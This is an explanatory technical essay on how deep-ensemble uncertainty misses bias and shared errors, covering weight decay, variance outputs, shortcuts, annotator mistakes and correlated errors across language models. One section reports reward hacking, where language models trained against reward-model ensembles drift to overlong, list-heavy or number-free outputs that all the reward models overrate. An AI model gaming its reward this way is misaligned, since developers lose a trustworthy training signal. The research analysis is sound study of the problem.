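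Regularization is a deliberate source of bias. Suppose a model with one weight $w$ estimates a constant, whose true value is 1, from ten measurements with noise variance 1. Their average, $\bar y$, has variance 0.1. Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ to the mean squared error, which moves the minimum from $\bar y$ to $\bar y/(1+\lambda)$. Early stopping has a similar effect. If the weight starts at a random value $w_0$ with mean 0 and variance 0.01, and training stops halfway to $\bar y$, the result is $(w_0 + \bar y)/2$.

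| Training | Squared bias | Data-sampling variance | Procedural variance | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Stopping halfway | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.278 |

A little weight decay reduces the error, because the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. But with $\lambda = 1$, the total variance falls to a quarter of its original value while the error almost triples. A method that measured the whole variance perfectly would therefore report much more confidence in a much worse prediction. Jiménez and colleagues make this argument for neural networks in general, because regularization limits how strongly a network can respond to chance features of its training sample, which lowers the variance and raises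 the bias.

The argument concerns the total variance, but a deep ensemble's spread estimates only the procedural part of it. In the example, stopping early raised that part from zero to 0.0025 because the weight kept half of its random starting value. The spread is still less than 1% of the error.

Weight decay can also remove the spread altogether. In Young's linear model with more weights than examples, the members disagree because training leaves their weights at different starting values along some directions in weight space. With any weight decay, training to convergence shrinks those starting values to zero, and all members reach the same solution. When the penalty is tiny, that solution is almost identical to the mean of an infinite ensemble trained without weight decay, so the error of the ensemble mean hardly changes.

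### How bias ends up in the noise estimate

Although the spread misses the bias, the variance output $\hat\sigma^2(x)$ can pick it up, because each network learns this output from its own errors. Fix the mean prediction at $\hat f(x)$ and ask which variance output $v$ minimises the expected Gaussian loss at $x$. The expected squared error on an outcome is $(f - \hat f)^2 + \sigma^2$, so the expected loss is

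$$\frac{\log v}{2} + \frac{(f-\hat f)^2 + \sigma^2}{2v}.$$

Its derivative with respect to $v$ is zero when

$$v = \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2(x).$$

The best variance output is therefore the noise plus the squared error of the mean prediction, and the "aleatoric" part of the ensemble's uncertainty includes both. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive this for a variance output that is the same at every input, and Jiménez and colleagues apply it to deep ensembles. (The version in the main text of their paper has the outcome $y$ in place of $f$, which would count the noise twice. Their appendix has the correct formula.)

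For the line fitted to the parabola, a constant variance output settles at $4/45 + 0.01 \approx 0.099$. The ensemble would then give this as the noise variance, about ten times the true value, and give an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The total matches the average squared error on new outcomes, so it is enough for a user who only needs the average size of the errors. But the ensemble attributes all of the error to noise, so a user deciding whether to try a better model would wrongly conclude that it wouldn't help.

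The total is also wrong at most individual inputs. The expected squared error is 0.454 at the ends of the range and 0.01 where the line crosses the curve, but the constant output is 0.099 in both places. A variance output that could vary freely with $x$ would fix this if the mean prediction stayed at 1/3. In practice both outputs train together, and the Gaussian loss gives less weight to errors where the variance output is large, so the mean can fit some regions better and others worse. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which adding a variance output made the predictions themselves worse.

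If the Bayesian estimates the noise variance instead of knowing it, the estimate also settles near 0.099, and the posterior variance with 100 examples rises from 0.0002 to 0.0020. That is close to the data-sampling variance of 0.0025, but only because the noise estimate now includes the curvature.

Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the noise in each training example separately, forcing the estimates to have mean zero. With uniform noise and many examples, their noise variance tends to

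$$\sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big),$$

where the variance is over inputs. This improves on the standard output by the square of the average gap. For the straight line, however, the average gap is zero, because the line is as far above the curve in some places as it is below it in others. The correction removes nothing, and the estimate stays at 0.099. The same is true of any least-squares fit with a freely adjustable constant term. They also describe a version for noise that varies with the input, which divides the data into segments and normalises each one. That could remove more of the bias, since the line is consistently too low or too high within a segment.

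The variance output works well when the mean prediction is accurate. In *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023) computed the enthalpies of molecules from an exact formula and added noise with a standard deviation of 20 kcal/mol for molecules containing nitrogen and 2 kcal/mol for the others. A network trained on about 700,000 molecules predicted standard deviations that averaged 20.0 kcal/mol for the first group and 2.35 kcal/mol for the second.

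In the next experiment, the noise depended on the sign of the enthalpy, with a standard deviation of 20 for positive values and 2 for negative ones. The noise estimates from the network's variance output averaged 19.5 and 2.4. An ensemble's spread, rescaled to the same overall average, was 11.5 and 10.6, so it barely distinguished the noisier molecules from the others. A user therefore can't discard the variance output and rely on the spread alone.

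Missing knowledge can also affect the noise estimate without any training errors. *Explainable uncertainty quantifications for deep learning-based molecular property prediction* describes an ensemble trained on QM9, a standard collection of molecules, with all nitrogen-containing molecules removed. The paper reports that the "aleatoric" estimate rose for test molecules containing nitrogen. The weights associated with nitrogen had received no training, so the variance output was as unreliable as the prediction.

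### Networks that fit their training data exactly

The formula for the variance output assumes that the mean prediction is fixed and doesn't depend on the outcomes used to learn the variance. Ordinary training breaks this assumption because a network learns the mean and the variance from the same examples. In Zhang and colleagues' derivation, the best constant variance output is the average squared residual on the training data, which shrinks as the network fits those data more closely.

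The size of this effect is known exactly for linear regression. With $p$ weights, $n$ examples and a correct model, the expected average squared training residual is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$, while the expected squared error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$. With half as many weights as examples, the variance output would be $0.5\sigma^2$, while the expected squared error on fresh outcomes would be $1.5\sigma^2$.

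When a network fits every label, all residuals are zero. The loss then falls without limit as the variance output approaches zero, unless the software sets a minimum variance. Noise and bias both disappear from the estimate. For example, a line trained on two noise-free points of the parabola, at $x = -0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, passes through both and predicts 0.25 everywhere. Its variance output approaches zero, and every seed gives the same line. The ensemble's total uncertainty therefore approaches zero, although its mean squared distance from the truth is 0.096.

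Bias raises the noise estimate, while overfitting lowers it. Zhang and colleagues say that the standard method "highly overestimates" the noise, which is true when bias has a larger effect than overfitting. Early stopping and weight decay keep residuals from vanishing, so the total includes some of the bias, but they also add to the bias. Learning the noise estimate from held-out examples would avoid vanishing residuals, but the estimate would still combine bias with noise.

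### How large the bias is in experiments

Jiménez and colleagues also measured bias on their synthetic curve. They trained models on repeated samples and recorded the mean deviation of the predictions from the true curve. The table shows this deviation squared, so that it can be compared with a variance. The last column gives the variance of the reference networks' predictions or, for the deep ensemble, its spread.

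| | Training examples | Mean deviation | Deviation squared | Variance or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 0.147 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble | 500 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Reference networks | 100 | 0.084 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Reference networks | 500 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

For the deep ensemble, the squared deviation is about three times the spread with 100 examples and two and a half times with 500. Without squaring, the ratios would be 21 and 25. For the reference networks, the deviation of 0.084 is twice the variance of 0.041, but the squared deviation is a sixth of the variance.

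Jiménez and colleagues conclude from the unsquared figures that bias is often larger than the estimates of epistemic uncertainty. After squaring, bias is still larger for five of the eight methods they tested with 100 examples and for six with 500. The exceptions include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, whose variances were far too large.

These figures are rough. The square of an average deviation is at most the average of the squared deviations, so the true squared bias could be larger, especially if it is concentrated at small $x$. But the ensemble's deviations come from five runs, too few to average out all of the sampling variance, so some of the deviation may not be bias. The deviations do fall as the data grows, as one would expect of estimation bias.

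At small $x$, where there is almost no noise, the networks were consistently wrong. The ensemble's noise estimate there was too high and its spread was low, as the formula for the variance output predicts. This persisted with 500 examples.

On the New York taxi data, the effect was much smaller on average. The true noise there is unknown, so Jiménez and colleagues used the variance output of an ensemble trained on all 1.2 million trips as a stand-in. That output averaged 0.1218, compared with 0.1222 for the deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips and 0.1127 for a bootstrapped ensemble. Over- and underestimates can cancel in these averages, and the paper reports larger discrepancies where the model was less accurate. The comparison also can't reveal any bias that the large-data ensemble shares, because that ensemble's variance output would include it.

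Heid and colleagues examined how the balance between bias and variance changes with the amount of data. They built a dataset of 7.9 million molecules whose enthalpies follow exactly from the arrangement of atoms and bonds, so the data has no noise. They trained ensembles of five graph networks, which represent each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. They used the members' predictions and the true values to estimate the error an infinitely large ensemble would have. They call this error bias, and they define variance as the difference between the actual error and the bias.

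Variance contributed only about 5 to 10% of the error with few training molecules, but 60 to 80% with many. All members trained on the same data, so the paper's "variance" comes from the seed alone, and its "bias" also includes the effect of the particular training sample.

The shares refer to absolute error, which makes the seed's contribution look smaller than squared error does. For example, if the shared error at one molecule is 1 and the seed adds Gaussian variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, the seed accounts for less than 1% of the mean absolute error but 20% of the mean squared error. If the shared errors and the seed's effects are both Gaussian across molecules, 5 to 10% of the absolute error corresponds to about 10 to 19% of the squared error, and 60 to 80% corresponds to 84 to 96%. The seed therefore explains less than a fifth of even the squared error when data is scarce.

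The quality of the ensemble's error bars followed the same pattern. Heid and colleagues built confidence intervals from the members' standard deviation and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. The intervals were accurate with about 700,000 molecules and badly wrong with 711 or 7,116, even though this task is noise-free and easy to learn. Many chemical datasets contain only hundreds or thousands of molecules, and Heid and colleagues advise against judging models trained on them by ensemble variance alone.

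Larger networks made the imbalance worse at intermediate amounts of data. As the hidden layers grew from 50 to 2,000 units, the bias error fell by a factor of about two and the variance error by a factor of about ten. The spread shrank with the variance error, so it accounted for a smaller share of the remaining error.

Some of the bias in these experiments came from choices that every member shared. A graph network must combine its results for each atom into one description of the molecule, by summing or averaging. Enthalpy grows with the number of atoms, and averaging discards that number. Heid and colleagues trained networks on QM9 molecules with seven to nine non-hydrogen atoms and found acceptable accuracy with either method on molecules of similar size. On molecules with one to six non-hydrogen atoms, networks that averaged had errors up to four orders of magnitude larger, and more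 training data didn't help.

The choice of input features also affects model bias. Adding the size of the rings in each molecule to the input reduced the network's mean absolute error on QM9 enthalpies from 0.30 to 0.19 eV, with 100,000 training molecules. Ring sizes can be worked out from the bonds, which were already in the input, so the extra error was not noise. Adding more ensemble members would not have removed it, because none of them had learned to use that information.

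### Whether an uncertainty estimate can include bias

Kato and colleagues distinguish three ways of treating misspecification. Some researchers assume that the model class is large enough to contain the truth, so there is no misspecification to count. Others count misspecification as part of epistemic uncertainty. The third group, which Kato and colleagues consider the most common, leaves it out even though it is present. They call for a uniform convention because researchers can't compare the methods without it.

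Jiménez and colleagues belong to the third group and count estimation bias as well. They argue that no method based on a distribution over predictions can represent bias, because the distribution has no access to the true probabilities. They therefore call a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty "fundamentally unattainable".

The conclusion holds for a deep ensemble's spread, because shared errors cancel in the spread, but it does not hold for every distribution over predictions. Bias depends on the model class and the training procedure. A Bayesian who considers parabolas as well as straight lines would be uncertain about the curvature at first, and that uncertainty would appear in the posterior variance. With more data, the posterior would settle on the parabola. Enlarging the class therefore turns some bias into variance. Kato and colleagues discuss this trade-off and warn that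 the class with the lowest total uncertainty need not have the lowest error. Some misspecification may always remain, since nobody can list every possible truth.

Labels also give some information about the truth. In the straight-line example, residuals on held-out data would be mostly positive at the ends and negative in the middle, so an analyst would see the curve. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias with held-out data. The impossibility therefore applies to what one can learn from the members' predictions alone.

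Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies to them with a theorem about two-class classifiers. The theorem concerns models that assign each input a distribution over probabilities, such as the predictions of an ensemble's members. All inputs that receive exactly the same distribution form a group, and the model is *epistemically calibrated* if, in every group, the share of inputs labeled 1 equals the mean of that distribution. For example, if an ensemble's two members predict 0.6 and 0.8 for the inputs in a group, 70% of those inputs should have the label 1.

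The theorem is that the spread of a calibrated model adds no information about the label once the mean is known. The proof is that if the share of 1s equals the mean in every group, it also equals the mean among all groups with a given mean and spread, so knowing the spread as well as the mean doesn't change the probability of a 1. Hoarau infers that a calibrated model can't encode bias in its spread, but that users can trust the model locally.

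A second result links calibration to squared error. Let $r$ be the share of 1s in a group, $\phi$ a member's prediction and $\Delta$ the mean prediction. Then, averaging over members,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(r - \phi)^2 = (r - \Delta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\phi).$$

This is the ambiguity decomposition again, with $r$ in place of the truth. The members' average squared error equals their variance exactly when $r = \Delta$, which is the definition of calibration. Hoarau presents this as a test of whether the reported uncertainty matches the actual error.

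The result is correct but barely constrains the size of the spread, since the condition $r = \Delta$ doesn't involve the variance. Suppose that half of all inputs have the label 1 and that the model can't distinguish them from the rest. For every input, two members could predict 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.4 and 0.6, or 0 and 1. The variance would be 0, 0.01 or 0.25, and the model would be epistemically calibrated in all three cases.

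"Locally" also needs care, because inputs in a group share the same predictions but may have very different true probabilities. Suppose a model's two members predict 0.4 and 0.6 on one set of inputs and 0.1 and 0.9 on another. The mean is 0.5 on both sets, and the variance is 0.01 on the first and 0.16 on the second. The true probabilities could be as follows.

| | Members predict | True probabilities, half of the inputs each | Variance | Squared gap between truth and mean |
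|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Case 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Case 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 or 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |

In both cases, half of the inputs in each group have the label 1, so the model is epistemically calibrated. In case 1, the spread equals the squared gap at every input, even if that gap is entirely bias. The theorem therefore allows the spread to encode the size of the bias, but not to show whether 1s are more or less common than the mean prediction implies. In case 2, the spread is 25 times too small for some inputs and far too large for others, and calibration reveals neither error. Calibration justifies trusting the model on average over a group, but not for an individual input.

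Jiménez and colleagues measure bias relative to the true probability at each input, while epistemic calibration averages over inputs with the same predictions. Hoarau notes this difference and describes the theorem as complementary to the earlier paper. A calibrated model has zero averaged bias by definition, so there is none for the spread to reflect.

Epistemic calibration still tests more than ordinary calibration does. It would detect a model that is calibrated overall but overconfident where its members disagree and underconfident where they agree. It can also detect some misspecification. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, where a straight boundary is optimal. It was one of the worst-calibrated methods on CIFAR-10, where a straight boundary isn't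 optimal. Detecting misspecification this way requires labels, as does any other check on the average error within a group.

Whether bias should count as epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what the user wants to decide. Someone who needs to know how far a prediction may be from the truth has to include all of the bias. Someone deciding whether to collect more data of the same kind needs to include only estimation bias, because more data can reduce it. More data would not reduce the approximation error in the parabola example, where the straight line would stay at 1/3 even after another million points.

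## Errors that all members share through data, architecture and pretraining

Whether an error counts as bias or variance depends on what we redraw. So far we have redrawn the seed and the training set and held everything else fixed: the architecture, the training settings (*hyperparameters*), the people who labelled the data, and any pretrained weights that the networks start from. An error from one of these sources is the same for every seed and dataset, so it counts as bias. If the members also differ in that source, part of the error becomes variance and appears in the spread.

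In the earlier weight-decay example, the true value is 1, and the model's average prediction over many datasets was 0.91 with a weak penalty and 0.50 with a strong one. If all members use the strong penalty, the squared bias is 0.25 and the spread includes none of it. If each member uses one of the two penalties at random, the average prediction is 0.70, the squared bias is 0.087, and the difference between the penalties adds 0.042 to the variance. Varying the penalty therefore turns about a third of the two settings' average squared bias (0.129) into variance. The rest remains bias because both penalties pull predictions toward zero.

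### The formula for correlated errors

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one member's errors across inputs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two members. The variance of the sum of $m$ errors has $m$ variance terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the error variance of the ensemble mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}.$$

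The spread averages $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both results for networks that score text, but the algebra holds for any ensemble. (They use the uncorrected spread, which divides by $m$.)

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and five members, the mean has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84, and the spread is 0.2. The table shows results for different correlations.

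| Correlation | Error variance, mean of five | Error variance, infinite ensemble | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

As the correlation $\rho$ between members rises, the spread falls and the error of the mean grows. The effective number of independent members in an ensemble of $m$ is $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.8, this number is 1.19 for five members and 1.25 for infinitely many.

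The predictions alone don't determine $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function to the truth, which subtracts it from every member's error. The predictions and their spread stay the same, but the shared error changes. Measuring the shared error therefore requires an outside reference, which has errors of its own. If the reference's errors are independent of the members' errors and have variance $\tau^2$, they add $\tau^2$ to every measured variance and covariance. For example, if the members' errors are independent with variance 1 and the reference's errors also have variance 1, the measured correlation is 0.5 instead of 0. A reference that makes the same mistakes as the members hides their shared error and lowers the measured correlation.

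### Labels

Suppose annotators sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous and mislabel a random 10%. A classifier trained on enough of these labels gives the right class a probability of about 0.9, so the mistakes act like noise. Now suppose the annotators always label one poisonous species as edible. All members of the ensemble learn that it is edible, so they agree on the wrong label.

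The usual remedies don't help with the second kind of mistake. A new training set labeled by the same annotators would contain it too, so even a perfect estimate of the data-sampling variance would leave it out. Held-out labels from those annotators would also contain it, so the ensemble would score well on the photographs it gets wrong.

If several annotators had labelled the same photographs, one could train each member on a different annotator's labels. The spread would then include differences between the annotators' labels, but not mistakes they all make, for instance because of an error in their instructions.

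### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. Identically trained networks would probably share this defect and all predict cancer for a harmless mole with ink around it.

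Shortcuts can also make members disagree. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, sorted the MNIST digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. They added a shortcut to some training sets by coloring the images red, green or blue according to class. In other sets, they colored only a single pixel in the corner. The shortcut was present in 50, 95 or 100% of the training images. They then trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on uncolored zeros, which none of the networks had seen.

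Without a shortcut, the members disagreed to varying degrees. When every training image was fully colored, they made predictions with almost complete confidence and disagreed almost as much as possible. These networks had learned little about shapes. Their accuracy on uncolored digits from the three training classes was 41%, compared with 97% for networks trained without a shortcut. Because they were trained only on colored images, their predictions on uncolored ones depended on the seed.

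Wimmer and colleagues say that the near-total disagreement held for virtually all the zeros, but their plots show only the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence. Three members choosing at random among three classes would each pick a different class on 22% of images, so one can't tell from the plots alone how common the disagreement was.

The single pixel had a similar but weaker effect. When every training image contained it, the members began to agree again later in training, even though they had still never seen anything like the zeros. Wimmer and colleagues note that networks can also all learn the same shortcut and never disagree.

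The experiment didn't test images with a misleading cue, such as a red 8. Red marked the digits 1 to 3 in training, so members that rely on color would probably agree on the wrong class. Disagreement is therefore better at flagging images where a familiar cue is missing than images where it is misleading.

D'Amour and colleagues study a different kind of failure, in which the training data doesn't determine which cues a network should use. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 image networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

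They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two networks gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones. For 30 larger networks that started from the same pretrained weights, the figures were 6% and 25%.

So disagreement rises on unfamiliar photographs, as users of ensembles hope, but shared errors rise too. The larger networks had an accuracy of 52.0% on ObjectNet, and pairs of them agreed on 74.7% of the photographs. Both networks in a pair can have been right on at most 52.0%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 22.7%. By a similar calculation, they did so on at most 10.6% of ImageNet photographs.

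### Pretraining and reward models

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text and then *fine-tune* it, or train it further for a particular task. Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model share what that model learned. The effect of this has been clearest in *reward models*, networks that score a language model's outputs during training and usually learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs. A language model trained to get high scores tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, which is known as *reward hacking*.

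The standard experiment on the effect of pretraining comes from *Helping or Herding?*, in which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The members of a five-model ensemble could therefore differ in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. The pretraining seed also determined which part of the text collection a model saw, so comparing these two kinds of ensemble covers some variation in pretraining data.

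On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. To test them when their scores are used to choose outputs, Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model write 64 summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original language model. In the dialogue task, the language model wrote 32 replies to each prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons won when the largest reward models were used and their scores were averaged.

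| Reward | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Another measurement shows how much error goes undetected when reward models share a pretraining seed. The reward model that picked the best of 64 summaries gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining seed gave them 2.63, and those with other seeds gave them 2.35. Without selection, all three averages were 0.67. So the selecting model overrated its choices by 0.53 compared with models with other seeds, but by only 0.25 compared with models with the same seed. At the two smaller model sizes, the same-seed comparison detected less than a third of the overrating found with other seeds.

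Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared important errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data but about half of the trained models' outputs. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Language models trained against each reward model alone changed in the same ways.

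Some of these habits came from the labels. People slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries with more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. But lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, so a preference in the labels can't explain the lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

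The larger reward model used to judge the summaries was trained on the same preference data, so it probably shared some of these errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different language model as the judge, ensembles still did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking.

### Penalties for disagreement

A common response to reward hacking is to lower the score of an output when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula,

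$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the reward models' scores $r$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. For very large $\beta$, the formula gives the mean score, and for $\beta$ close to zero it gives the lowest. In between, it is approximately the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

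None of these versions can correct a shared error. If every reward model overrates an output by $c$, then $\tilde r$ rises by $c$ too, whatever $\beta$ is. Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since subtracting the standard deviation from the mean made little difference, and at the largest size the plain mean did slightly better.

Selecting the highest-scoring output makes shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when a user keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ outputs, the expected overestimate of its score is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the error variance of the ensemble mean. This assumes that the errors average to zero and are no more prone to extreme values than Gaussian ones. Averaging five reward models lowers this limit by 55% if their errors are independent, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

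### Recent reward-model ensembles

Pretraining a modern language model five times is too expensive for most groups, so many build ensembles from one pretrained model by adding several small output networks or several sets of small weight adjustments called LoRA adapters. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares both methods with two others, using base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. The base model's size and previous training mattered most, and the methods that left the base model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained on millions of preference pairs.

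All members of these low-compute ensembles share a base model, so their spread doesn't reflect the choice of base model, which made the most difference. The size of the spread also depends on a training penalty that the paper uses to preserve variety by keeping each member close to its random starting weights. The comparison doesn't cover reward hacking, because it doesn't use the reward models to train a language model.

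The spread of a reward model ensemble doesn't always indicate error. People's choices between two answers determine only the difference between the answers' scores. Without a correction, one reward model could score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another model does, and the spread would be large even though both rank the answers identically. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein et al. both prevent this by pulling the scores toward zero during training.

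Mixing reward models from different families doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of reward models would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones. However, they used another reward model as the reference, and the choice of reference matters a great deal. Two candidate references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

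A second test avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. The solution with the highest average score was correct for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single reward models achieved on average. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging them.

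### Separately built language models

Models from different companies differ in much more than their seeds, but they still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
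|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. But two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times as often as random guesses would. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. Replacing the members of a mixed ensemble with better models may therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

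Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so models can be expected to agree on errors more often than random guessing would predict. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise these figures, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. Both effects make it harder to say why the models agree, but an ensemble is still wrong when all its members choose the same plausible wrong answer.

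Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. By the formula above, averaging five such models would leave 72% of a single model's error variance, and averaging any number would leave at least 65%. Part of the correlation may come from inconsistencies in the human ratings, since all the models were compared with the same set.

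### What extra variety adds, and what it costs

Each additional source of variety brings its own errors into the spread, at a price.

| Members also differ in | What this adds to the spread | What they still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Effects of the settings that vary | Labels, architecture, pretraining | Some members have worse settings |
| Architecture | Differences between designs | Labels, training data, input features | Separate design and tuning |
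| Pretraining seed | Differences between pretrained models | Labels, architecture, type of pretraining text | One pretraining run per member |
| Developer | Differences between companies' models | Similar public text, common misconceptions | Running several large models, with little control over how they differ |

Variety among the members can make the prediction worse even as it makes the spread more informative. In the weight-decay example, mixing the two penalties brought some of the bias into the spread, but the squared bias of the mean was 0.087, compared with 0.008 for the weak penalty alone. The graph networks of Heid and colleagues are a more extreme case. They failed on small molecules if they averaged over atoms instead of summing. An ensemble of both kinds would have disagreed widely on small molecules, which is a useful warning, but its mean would have been far less accurate than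 that of the summing networks alone. One could use the mixed ensemble only for the warning and take the prediction from the better design.

The spread also becomes harder to interpret when an ensemble mixes architectures. Software draws seeds from a fixed distribution, so the variance over seeds is well defined. Architectures have no such distribution, so the variance depends on which ones the user includes and in what proportions. If two architectures give predictions that differ by $\Delta$, an equal mix has a variance of $0.25\Delta^2$, but a nine-to-one mix has only $0.09\Delta^2$. If both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, $\Delta$ is zero, so the variance between them is zero for every mix despite the error.

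## Why disagreement often predicts error all the same

Ensemble members tend to disagree more about inputs they get wrong, even though the spread doesn't measure bias or the effect of the training sample. On several standard image datasets, their disagreement rate is close to their error rate.

### Bias and variance that rise together

Textbooks usually present bias and variance as a trade-off, in which more flexible models have less of one and more of the other. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models*, looked at individual test inputs instead and found that the two rise together. For each input $x$, they averaged the class probabilities of many trained networks. They compared this average, $\bar p(x)$, with the label, written as a list $e_y$ that has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the prediction of one network,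 their definitions are

$$\text{squared bias} = \lVert \bar p(x) - e_y \rVert^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\lVert p_\theta(x) - \bar p(x) \rVert^2.$$

On correctly classified inputs, the variance was roughly equal to the squared bias. Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the two quantities for four networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The lines explained between 97.7 and 99.6% of the variation, with slopes between 0.88 and 0.96. With a slope of 0.9, a 10,000-fold drop in squared bias goes with a 4,000-fold drop in variance. (A table caption in the paper gives the logarithm of the bias, not of its square, but only the squared version fits the claim.)

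The pattern also appeared when BERT, a language model, sorted questions into 47 types. The pattern was absent in very small networks and became clearer as the networks grew.

If this alignment holds for the variance over seeds, it would seem to let a user estimate the bias from the spread. In the main experiments, the networks differed in both their initial weights and their bootstrap samples of the data, so their variance was not the spread of a deep ensemble. But Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment without resampling, varying only the initial weights and the data order, and the plots hardly changed. So the alignment does seem to apply to deep ensembles.

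The restriction to correctly classified inputs is a more serious limit. When the ensemble's top class is correct, the predictions alone determine the "squared bias", so the alignment on these inputs means only that less confident ensembles have a larger spread. Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction for the top class is 0.9. If the ensemble is right, the squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it is wrong, the squared bias is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large, even though the members' predictions could be the same in both cases.

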